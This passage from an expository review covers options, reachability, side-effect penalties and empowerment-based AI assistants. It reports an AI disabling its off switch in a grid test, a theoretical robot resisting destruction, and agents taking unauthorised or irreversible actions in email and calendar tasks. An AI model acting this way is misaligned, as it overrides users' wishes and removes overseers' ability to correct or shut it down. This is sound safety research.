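Dean and colleagues audited such models using about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. In a model with 16 numbers per film, about 60% of films passed their test of availability for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. In models with 256 or 512 numbers per film, about 99% passed. They conclude that the small model makes only about 60% of films available, but a film can fail their test and still be available, so the true figure may be higher. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If the service never recommends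 these films, few people will rate them, which may keep them unavailable.

A larger model doesn't necessarily give an individual more control. A user may need to be able to change as many ratings as there are numbers in each film's list to reach everything available. When Dean and colleagues let users react to only five new films, the smaller models gave them more recourse. Five random films also gave slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings.

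Many recommenders add some randomness. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore calculate the highest probability of a recommendation that a user could achieve:

$$\rho^*(u,i)=\max_{a}P(\text{the system recommends item } i \text{ to user } u \text{ after action } a).$$

Randomness can increase the number of options that seem available to someone while reducing her control over which one she gets. Suppose an app has 100 trips, and Dana can bring any of 20 to the top by changing her ratings. The app shows the top trip 90% of the time and one of the others at random the rest of the time. Her best chance of seeing a given trip is 90% for each of those 20 and about 0.1% for each of the other 80. If the app instead shows one of the others half the time, these figures change to 50% and about 0.5%. The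 share of trips with at least a one-in-500 chance would rise from 20% to 100%, but Dana would be much less likely to get a trip she asked for.

Curmei and colleagues also suggest measuring *lift*, which is the highest probability a user can achieve divided by the probability if she does nothing. For a trip that Dana could move to the top but that isn't there yet, lift falls from 891 to 99 when the app becomes more random. This drop correctly reflects her loss of control, but they warn that a very high lift may only reflect a tiny starting probability.

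In their audit, they also measured how closely a film's chance of being recommended followed its average rating. With a recommender based on similar items, the rank correlation was 0.95 by default and 0.94 when users did everything possible to get each film. With a model like those in the earlier audit, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.57. Users could therefore reduce the second system's bias towards popular films, but could do almost nothing about the first's.

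Making items reachable doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. Curmei and colleagues prove this by adding one more number to each item's list, chosen so that every item becomes a corner of the cloud. The travel app would add 0 for the resort and the capital and about 8.2 for the seaside town. Every user starts with a weight of 0 on the new number, so no prediction changes. But if Dana could raise that weight to 0.2, the town would be worth about 5.6 to her, which would put it first if she liked beaches and cities equally.

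This is encouraging for designers, but it also shows how little reachability may mean in practice. A company could make every item reachable without changing anyone's current recommendations. To benefit, Dana would have to discover which ratings raise the new weight. The proof also assumes she can rate enough items and give them any number, not just one to five stars. Curmei and colleagues accept that their measure assumes users who know exactly how the model works, so high reachability is necessary for real access but doesn't guarantee it. Dean and colleagues similarly warn that such an audit could make an unfair system look fair if its assumptions about effort don't match what people do.

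People can also find items by following links from one recommendation to the next. *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015) simulated such users on two datasets. Under realistic constraints, the simulated users couldn't navigate any of the recommendation networks. Simply making the recommendations more varied improved the results.

### Undoing actions and leaving a service

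Dana's travel app could also record what share of its actions she can undo. This share is easy to inflate if every action counts equally. Suppose booking a trip takes ten actions, eight of which are reversible, including buying a refundable ticket. The company then adds thirty trivial reversible steps, such as starring a hotel or saving a search, and makes the ticket non-refundable. The share of reversible actions rises from 80% to 92.5% (37 of 40), but Dana can no longer get her money back for the ticket.

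It would be better to weight each action by how much Dana would lose if she couldn't undo it, which is the $L$ in the earlier break-even calculation. The company would also have to record how long she has to undo it, what this costs, and whether she can do it without the assistant.

The cost of leaving the service matters too. If moving to a rival would cost Dana €40 in fees and effort, the assistant can be worth up to €40 less to her than the rival before she has reason to switch. Testers could measure this cost by closing an account, exporting its data and setting up the same bookings and preferences elsewhere, recording the time and money they spend.

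Again, the figure can improve while her position gets worse. An export might take five minutes instead of two days because the company has stopped including her past bookings, so a new assistant would have to learn her habits from scratch. Leaving may also become easier just as the company buys its only good rival. Testers therefore need to check what someone can do after leaving as well as how quickly she can leave.

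### Do an assistant's replies support the user's choices?

Dana's options also depend on how her assistant talks to her. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test whether AI assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions. They use 3,000 simulated requests to test six behaviours, which are whether an assistant

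- asks for crucial missing information,
- respects the user's values,
- corrects false information,
- leaves important decisions to the user,
- helps her to learn, and
- avoids posing as a friend, partner or professional adviser.

Another language model marks each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting points for each fault. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a result in statistics without being told the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer directly and scored 0.

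The test of values is especially relevant to people whose preferences change, because a new preference may look like a mistake. In the test, a simulated user must choose between something unusual that she cares about, such as palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers her towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 language models and found low to moderate support for agency overall. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but did worst on this test. An overall score would therefore be a poor guide for someone who mainly wants an assistant to accept her unusual choices.

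An assistant could score higher by asking Dana a sensible question before every booking and refusing to choose between two flights for her, but she would get less of what she wants and lose the option of delegating the decision. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, and they advise against treating the results as a score to maximise. The benchmark also measures what an assistant writes, not what it does later. For example, an assistant could ask whether Dana wants a refundable ticket and then hold the booking in an account she can't open.

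The company could check for this by giving testers goals and seeing whether they succeed. One tester might try to cancel a trip, another to book a trip to a town the app never recommends, and another to move everything to a rival. The success rates would directly estimate Heitzig and Potham's $C_g$, apart from the discount for delay. Publishing each rate would be better than combining them, since Heitzig and Potham's formula can favour one certain goal over two likely ones. An outsider should choose the goals and change them regularly, because a company that knew the list could make those few things easy and neglect everything else.

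## How can an agent do its task without closing off other options?

If a company scores Dana's assistant only on whether it books her trip, the assistant has no reason to care what else the booking rules out. AI researchers call such unintended losses *side effects*. Nobody can list them all in advance, so several researchers have proposed a general charge for lost options:

$$\text{score}=R-\lambda D.$$

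Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $D$ measures the options the agent has closed off compared with some baseline, such as doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to keep options open. At $\lambda=0$ the agent ignores side effects. If $\lambda$ is very high, the agent may do nothing, since most actions close off some option.

### Three versions on one small grid

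Suppose a robot is in a room of two rows of three squares. It starts in the top left square, its goal is the top right square, and a vase stands between them. The robot gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. It can walk straight through in two moves, breaking the vase and scoring 8, or go round by the bottom row in four moves and score 6. With no penalty for breaking the vase, the robot walks straight through because that scores higher.

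The first version counts the states that the robot can no longer reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as 1 if the robot is already there, and less the more steps it needs. If the robot is perfectly patient, reachability is simply 1 for states it can get to and 0 for the rest. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states $s$, comparing the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

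$$D_{RR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right).$$

A state of the room consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. There are five states with the vase intact, because the robot can't stand on the vase's square without breaking it, and six with it broken. At the start the patient robot can reach all 11. Once it breaks the vase it can reach only six, so $D_{RR}$ is 5/11, or about 0.45. If we apply this penalty once, the robot goes round the vase when $0.45\lambda$ is more than the 2 points it loses by the detour, which happens when $\lambda$ is above 4.4.

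Earlier methods penalized an agent only for losing the ability to return to its starting state. The penalty is the same for every irreversible act, so a robot that has to break an egg to make an omelette gets no additional penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. Comparing the number of reachable states has a similar weakness, because the number stays the same when one option replaces another. If Dana's assistant gives up her only chance of Lisbon but gains her a chance of Porto, she has as many options as before. Relative reachability checks each state separately, so it would still penalize the loss of Lisbon.

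The second version replaces states with other things the agent might have to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call it *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could expect to earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The agent then maximises

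$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1: standing in the bottom left corner, standing in the bottom right corner, and standing below an unbroken vase. Breaking the vase rules out only the third, so the fraction is 1/3 and the robot goes around the vase if $\lambda$ is above 6. None of the goals has to be the one people care about. Turner and colleagues propose that an act that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. In one of their tests, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

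This version also penalizes *gains* in what the agent could do. A robot that disables its off switch can achieve much more than it could have done when switched off, and a penalty only for losses would not count this. But penalizing gains also discourages useful changes. If Dana asked her assistant to help her get a visa, the penalty would grow with every trip that the assistant could then book.

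Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason that side effects matter, which is that we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their agent earns a bonus at the end of its task for being able to do an unknown next one:

$$\lambda\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s).$$

$F(i)$ is the chance that the next task is to reach state $i$, and $V_i(s)$ is how well the agent could do this from its current state $s$. (The agent also gets a small part of the bonus at each earlier step, because its task might end there.) If the next task is equally likely to be reaching any of the 11 states, a patient robot gets a bonus of $\lambda$ if it goes round the vase and $6\lambda/11$ if it breaks it. The difference is $5\lambda/11$, the same as under relative reachability, so the robot again goes round if $\lambda$ is above 4.4.

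### What should the agent compare its actions with?

Each version needs a baseline, and a poor one can make an agent do things that nobody wants. The simplest baseline is the starting state. This works if only the agent changes things, but other people also close off options. Suppose Dana's sister is about to take the last room in a hotel where Dana might have wanted to stay. An assistant that tries to preserve every option that was available this morning has a reason to stop the sister.

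Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a robot in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once she eats it, the robot can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. Robots that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, although this didn't help them reach their goal. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, but close to 1 with either baseline that assumes inaction.

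One such baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing *from the start*. The customer eats her sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But with this baseline, the robot may undo its own work. In another test, it earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so saving it departs from the baseline, and the robot incurs a penalty at every step. With the version of relative reachability that accounts for time, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An assistant with this fault might renew an expiring seat reservation at Dana's request and then cancel it.

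The third baseline assumes that the agent did nothing only at the *latest* step. The robot is penalized once for moving the vase, when it moves it, and gains nothing by putting it back. All the penalties passed the vase test with this baseline. However, it can fail to prevent harm that comes later. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of a robot that must open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for this predicted damage when it opens the door, but after that the baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door. It would have a reason if the baseline were inaction from the start.

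Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both restore what would have happened without the robot. We want the robot to close the door but not to put the vase back, only because saving the vase was its task. A baseline that ignores the task therefore can't distinguish the two acts, although the penalty can be designed to reduce the problem. If the penalty counts only states the robot can no longer reach, and ignores how long reaching a state takes, the robot isn't penalized for saving the vase, because it could still break it later.

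"Doing nothing" can also be a bad default to measure side effects against. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so compared with that default, it would not be penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but someone then has to choose a sensible default for each kind of task.

### How well do the penalties work?

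The 2020 tests on small grids compared the bonus for future tasks with a reward for being able to return to the start. The figures are average side effects per episode, except in the sushi column, which counts interference with the dish. In the last two columns, the robot had to collect coins without pushing two or three boxes into places where it couldn't get them back.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
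|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start did nothing in the box and coin tasks, because the robot could not finish them without making an irreversible move. The exact calculation with a baseline avoided every side effect but ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three boxes but caused about one side effect per episode.

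In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying eight values for each penalty in each test and keeping the one with the best score. That score included the side effects that the agent was supposed to avoid without being told, and a designer who could calculate it wouldn't need the penalty. In 2020 they instead used the highest value that still let the agent complete its task. Those results are more convincing because this method requires no knowledge of the side effects.

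Turner and colleagues' 2019 comparison used five grids, including one with an off switch. Attainable utility preservation passed all five, relative reachability three and an ordinary agent two. Relative reachability used inaction from the start as its baseline and penalized only losses. When they gave their own method the same baseline, it failed the vase-on-a-belt test, and when they made it penalize only losses, it disabled the off switch. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their baseline and penalty, so the difference in scores reflects those two choices more than whether a method counts states or rewards.

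Grids like these have at most a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game with billions of states in which coloured cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. It also warned that penalties of this kind needed more research before use in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward function. This reward was the output of a neural network that compressed what the agent saw, while moving at random, into one number. Side effects were disturbances to green cells, which the task reward ignored.

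The results varied a good deal between tasks. On the easiest building task, the agent caused 28% as many side effects as the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and on one where new cells kept appearing, it caused 39% as many. It earned more reward than that algorithm on both. With more green cells in the way, it caused 63% as many side effects and earned less reward. On a task about removing red cells, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. Even the 28% figure is uncertain, because in a second set of runs on the easiest task, with the same main settings, the agent caused just over half as many side effects as the algorithm without a penalty.

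A crude penalty for every changed cell led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward, and usually none where new cells kept appearing. Turner and colleagues mostly tested agents in the environments where they had trained them, so the figures are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. When they raised $\lambda$ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Irreversible actions by language-model agents

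Dana's assistant can't calculate relative reachability exactly, because nobody can list every state of her inbox, calendar and bank account. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers. They raise or lower $\lambda$ after each step to keep the rate of violations near a chosen target. Other recent work labels each action by how reversible it is.

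Side effects are common enough in AI assistants to matter. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model did something the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. Models that completed similar shares of their tasks differed by a factor of up to 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions, so a company that chose an assistant by its success rate could easily pick one that takes them often. Some of these actions may have been reversible, since a user can move a calendar entry back, though they can't unsend a message.

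*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes her request while the agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as looking up a fare; those the agent can undo exactly; those it can make up for at a cost, such as booking a ticket with a cancellation fee; and those it can't make up for. When the request changes, the agent finds the first action in the last two classes that no longer fits the request, goes back to just before it, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, including travel arrangements, this gave results about as good as starting from scratch, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

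Zhai and colleagues conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. This follows almost directly from how they define the four classes, but it usefully implies that a cleverer planner can't recover a non-refundable fare after buying it. Their rule can also undo too much. Suppose the assistant books a Friday flight and then a museum ticket that is valid on any day, and Dana moves the trip to Saturday. Under the rule as written, the assistant would cancel both and pay any fee on the museum ticket, although only the flight conflicts with her new request.

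Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, count an action as destructive if nobody can take it back, even if it deletes nothing. Sending an email counts because somebody may already have read it. They trained small models on tools labelled this way, under rules that included asking before any destructive action. One model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 52% to 81% on harder ones. But its caution carried over only partly to new tools, because it had learned to be careful with particular tool names. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little, so it seems unwise to rely on the model alone to respect them.

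A separate program can check each action before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (2026) describes one that uses labels to score how reversible actions are and blocks those that score too low. If every label has full weight, an action the agent can undo exactly scores 1, and one it can make up for scores 1 minus the share lost, so buying a ticket with a 20% cancellation fee scores 0.8. Buying a ticket with free cancellation for 24 hours scores 1 until the deadline and 0 afterwards. Someone has to write the labels correctly, and they can become wrong when an airline changes its terms.

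### Whose options does the penalty protect?

Heitzig and Potham point out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the *agent* can still do. This hardly matters in the grid, because a vase the robot breaks is broken for everyone. But an assistant that moves Dana's reservation into its own account can still change or cancel the trip, so it receives little or no penalty for taking that ability from her.

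One remedy is to calculate $D$ from what Dana could achieve, for example with Heitzig and Potham's measure of capability, so that the penalty applies to the transfer. The assistant then has to model Dana's behaviour, which is harder to get right than a model of its own abilities.

Even a penalty based on Dana's options can work against her. If she wants the fixed ticket to her sister's wedding because it commits her to going, losing the option to change it is part of what she wants, so the assistant should leave that loss out of $D$.

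### Two simpler rules

A designer could instead forbid irreversible acts altogether. In the grid, the robot would go round the vase however long the detour. The rule needs no $\lambda$, and a large enough reward can't override it, which is what we want if the act would delete the only copy of Dana's photographs. But many ordinary tasks require an irreversible act. A robot under this rule could never make an omelette, and Dana's assistant could never send an email. It is more practical to forbid only a short list of serious acts. Krakovna and colleagues say such constraints work well when we know exactly what the agent must avoid.

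The other rule is to satisfice first and use options to choose among what remains. Let $U(a)$ be how well action $a$ does the task, $\tau$ the standard it must meet, and $O(a)$ how much it leaves open. The agent picks

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a:\,U(a)\ge\tau}O(a).$$

With a standard of 5, both routes through the room are good enough, so the robot goes round and saves the vase. With a standard of 7, only the direct route is good enough, and the vase breaks. This rule improves on picking at random among the good-enough actions, which would sometimes break the vase even with a standard of 5. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method of setting $\lambda$ as high as the task allows comes close to this rule.

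The rule doesn't require putting a value on options, which is convenient but can be wasteful. If Dana's standard is any fare up to €500, her assistant will pay €499 for a ticket she can change for free, even if a €400 ticket is available with a €5 change fee. The rule also rewards the agent for creating options, not just preserving them. In the sushi test, the agent whose bonus for future tasks had no baseline took the customer's dish. The assistant should therefore count only the options Dana would have had anyway.

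### Choosing a fare

Suppose a fixed fare costs €400 and a fully refundable one costs €460. If $q$ is the chance that Dana cancels, the refundable fare costs her €$460(1-q)$ on average, so it is cheaper than the fixed fare when $q$ is above 60/460, or about 0.13.

We can also write this choice as a penalty. The assistant adds a charge of $\lambda$ for the lost refund to the fixed fare, and buys the refundable fare if $\lambda$ is more than the €60 difference in price. The right charge is the refund multiplied by the chance that Dana will need it, $460q$, which is above 60 when $q$ is above about 0.13. So in this case the assistant can calculate $\lambda$ from a measured rate of change instead of choosing it arbitrarily.

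Suppose we estimate from Dana's log, after correcting for noise, that she has a 3% chance each month of permanently losing interest in a planned trip. For a flight four months away, $q$ is $1-0.97^4$, or about 11.5%, so the assistant should buy the fixed fare. At five months, $q$ is about 14.1%, and it should buy the refundable one. If the true rate is 4% a month, $q$ is about 15.1% at four months, so an error of one percentage point in the monthly rate would change which fare the assistant should buy.

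Such errors are easy to make. If Dana has cancelled three of her last 20 trips, her estimated cancellation rate is 15%, which favours the refundable fare. If one of those cancellations was due to a booking mistake that the company has since corrected, the rate is 10%, which favours the fixed fare. Chance alone could also mislead the assistant, because someone with a true rate of 10% will cancel three or more trips out of 20 about a third of the time.

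Fortunately, the errors that most easily reverse the choice are also the cheapest:

| True chance of cancelling | Fixed fare | Refundable fare, on average | Loss from choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €400 | €451 | €51 |
| 10% | €400 | €414 | €14 |
| 13% | €400 | €400 | about €0 |
| 20% | €400 | €368 | €32 |
| 40% | €400 | €276 | €124 |

The assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of $q$, but it should avoid a large error, such as assuming that Dana never cancels when she actually cancels two trips in five. The simpler rules don't use $q$. An assistant that isn't allowed to buy non-refundable tickets always pays €460, which costs a traveller who cancels only 2% of her trips an average of €51 more per booking than the fixed fare would. The tie-breaking rule also leads the assistant to pay €460 every time if the ceiling is €500, but to buy the fixed fare every time if the ceiling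 is €450. These rules make more sense when the assistant knows almost nothing about $q$, or when a mistake would be far more serious than losing the price of a plane ticket.

The terms of the refund can matter as much as the cancellation rate. If the airline repays Dana in vouchers worth only 70% of their face value to her, cancelling still costs her €138. The refundable fare is then cheaper only when $q$ is above 60/322, or about 0.19, so at a measured rate of 15% the assistant should buy the fixed fare.

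## Do assistants trained to widen people's options help them?

An assistant can avoid closing off people's options by doing very little. Several researchers have gone further and tried to build assistants that increase what people can do. These assistants aren't told what people want and don't need to guess. The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant works out a person's goal from her behaviour and then helps her reach it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this as an *assistance game*, in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows. If Dana looks at three beach resorts, an assistant that infers goals may conclude that she wants a beach holiday. It will be wrong if she was only curious or later changes her mind.

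### Helping without knowing the goal

Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed assistance via empowerment in 2020. They tested it on a grid where a simulated person has to reach a goal square and an assistant can move blocks out of her way. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), the assistant simulates random moves and measures how much the end points vary. If blocks surround the person, every random walk ends near where it began, so the assistant moves a block to increase that variation. This works less well in complicated surroundings, where random moves are a poor guide to what the person could do.

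Myers and colleagues made the objective easier to learn by using the person's effective empowerment. They estimated it much as EELMA does for AI agents, by comparing predictions of later states with and without knowledge of her latest action. The assistant gets more reward when knowing her action improves the prediction, so it learns to put her in positions where her actions have more effect on what happens later.

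They also prove a link between this objective and how well people do. Let $\mathcal E$ be the person's effective empowerment, added up over time, and $J$ the reward she earns, averaged over the goals she might have. Then

$$J\ \ge\ \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal E},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses what serves her goal. The proof assumes that

- she chooses by a noisy rule like the one Heitzig and Potham use for menus,
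- her reward function is random, with no state more likely than another to be one she wants,
- she and the assistant could eventually reach any state, and
- the measure of empowerment looks far enough ahead.

If $\mathcal E$ becomes four times as large, the guaranteed minimum for $J$ doubles. But $J$ could still fall if it was well above the minimum, so the theorem doesn't show that more empowerment always increases reward. The average also covers goals that hardly anyone has. An assistant could raise the average by making it easier for Dana to spend the night in an airport while making it harder for her to reach Lisbon.

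In the grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. The figures are average rewards in three kitchens:

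| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat random moves by 21% to 40%. It also beat the assistant that inferred the reward, but that assistant did no better than random in two of the kitchens, even though a cook's goal in a cooking game is easy to guess. The comparison is therefore better evidence about one method of inference than about inference in general. The cook was a program trained to imitate people, and Myers and colleagues didn't test their assistant with real people.

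They acknowledge that widening options can conflict with what someone wants. Having a child limits the kinds of holiday a couple can take, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child. An assistant that values only Dana's options would also have a reason to steer her away from the fixed ticket to her sister's wedding.

### Writing only the predictable part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that begins well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The new method, called Empower, trains an assistant to stop before that happens:

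1. Take a program that already exists and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model read the part before the cut and calculate how likely each token of the real continuation is. The model doesn't see what problem the program is meant to solve.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and mark the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

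If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. A travel assistant trained this way might fill in Dana's name and passport number, then stop at the date.

The connection with empowerment is that a predictable action reveals little about the future. If the assistant performs such actions, a larger share of the person's own actions will make a difference. However, an unpredictable choice isn't always important. A programmer might call a variable `total` or `result`, and the assistant would stop there even if she didn't care which. A predictable choice can also matter a great deal to the few people who would choose differently. If 95% of travellers buy the non-refundable fare, an assistant with a threshold of 0.8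 may select it for Dana too. Someone whose preferences have just changed is especially likely to want something the model doesn't predict.

### Did it help programmers?

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a large language model playing the programmer. At each turn this simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. They report that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline that they had fine-tuned (trained further) to write the programmer's next 20 tokens. Their detailed results give a gain that large for only one of six combinations of models:

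| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Solved with Empower | Solved with the 20-token baseline | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
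| Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |

The average gain across the six is about 107%. The baseline was also weak, since fine-tuning an assistant to write 20 tokens often made it less helpful. Compared with the best alternative in each row, Empower's gains range from 10% to 151%, which is still good evidence that the method works in this setting. Empower also did better than assistants trained to write stretches of random length, which suggests that where an assistant stops matters, not just how much it writes.

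The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of stopping early, because the simulated programmer, unlike a real one, couldn't change code once it was in the program. If it accepted a suggestion with a bug, the bug stayed.

The study with real people had 18 participants. Each spent 25 minutes on one of two Python problems without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20-token suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

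Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). That p-value comes from a test that looked only for a preference for Empower, and a test for a preference either way would give about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. Empower also made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so most participants preferred the assistant that gave them fewer suggestions they accepted.

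Participants deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.9 with the other assistant, but Empower's suggestions were about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted about 22% of what they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the other assistant. Participants found Empower less annoying, which is a benefit. But Ellis and colleagues don't report whether either assistant helped people solve the problem, so the study doesn't show that Empower made them more capable.

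The assistant in this study also stopped much later than those in the simulations. By Ellis and colleagues' formula, the simulations used a threshold of 80%, while the user study used about 6%, because people in a pilot study had liked that version. At 6%, an assistant can write past three choices between two equally likely options without stopping, since its chance of guessing all three correctly is 12.5%. So the user study doesn't show that people want an assistant to stop at every real decision.

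### What if the user's goal changes?

None of these experiments changed the user's goal partway through a task, which is the case where an assistant that doesn't guess goals should have the greatest advantage. Ellis and colleagues' participants worked on the same problem throughout and had already spent 25 minutes on it before they saw an assistant. A direct test would change the specification halfway through and measure how much work the programmer had to redo with each assistant.

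The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because effective empowerment reflects only what people currently do. An assistant trained with someone who always books city trips gets no reward for keeping trips to the hills possible. Myers and colleagues consider it a strength that their method helps people reach the states they want rather than all possible states, but this is also a weakness for someone whose wants are about to change. Empower has a similar problem because it learns from programs that somebody has already written.

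### An assistant that pursues human power alone

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by counting every goal a person might have, whatever she does now. Their proposed robot's only objective is human power, added up over people and time. They haven't tested it, but they derive what it would do in some simple situations.

The robot would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose Dana wants it to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the robot obeys immediately, she gets the wrong result 10% of the time. If it asks once for confirmation, she is right both times with probability 81% and wrong both times with probability 1%. If her two answers differ, they start again. She almost always gets what she wants, but each question takes time. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each step, her capability is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so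 the robot asks for confirmation once before acting.

This depends on how patient the robot thinks Dana is. With a discount factor below about 0.94, it would obey immediately. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so the robot would ask as often about playing a song as about deleting her photographs. But Heitzig and Potham give a separate reason for hesitating over irreversible acts, which is that Dana can still change her mind while the robot waits. The robot would obey eventually, because she couldn't reach her goal otherwise.

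The robot would also make binding commitments about its own behaviour. For example, if it commits never to move Dana's flight without asking, she can safely buy a train ticket for the same afternoon. The commitment removes some of the robot's options but gives her more. A robot that valued its own options would be less willing to make it. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and fully understands the commitment, but Heitzig and Potham accept that a robot usually couldn't explain every detail of a complicated plan. A binding commitment would also be hard to correct if the robot had misjudged what would help her.

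### Would it let people switch it off?

Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would usually let people pause it but would try to prevent them from destroying it. In their model, a person has more power while the robot is helping her, and each working button adds one bit to her power because it gives her another choice. Destroying the robot would end its help permanently, whereas pausing it only interrupts that help.

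In their numerical example, the robot's help raises Dana's power from 90 bits to 100. The robot keeps the pause button working if her chance of pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11. By their approximation, it leaves the destroy button working only if her chance of pressing it is below about 1 in 1,000. If the robot's help were worth 50 bits instead of 10, the same approximation would put the limit for the pause button at about 1 in 50.

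This is a serious problem for the proposal. The robot is most likely to disable a button when people are most likely to use it, and it allows people less control the more helpful it believes it is. A robot that overestimated how much it was helping Dana would resist being switched off because of that error, which is also why she should switch it off.

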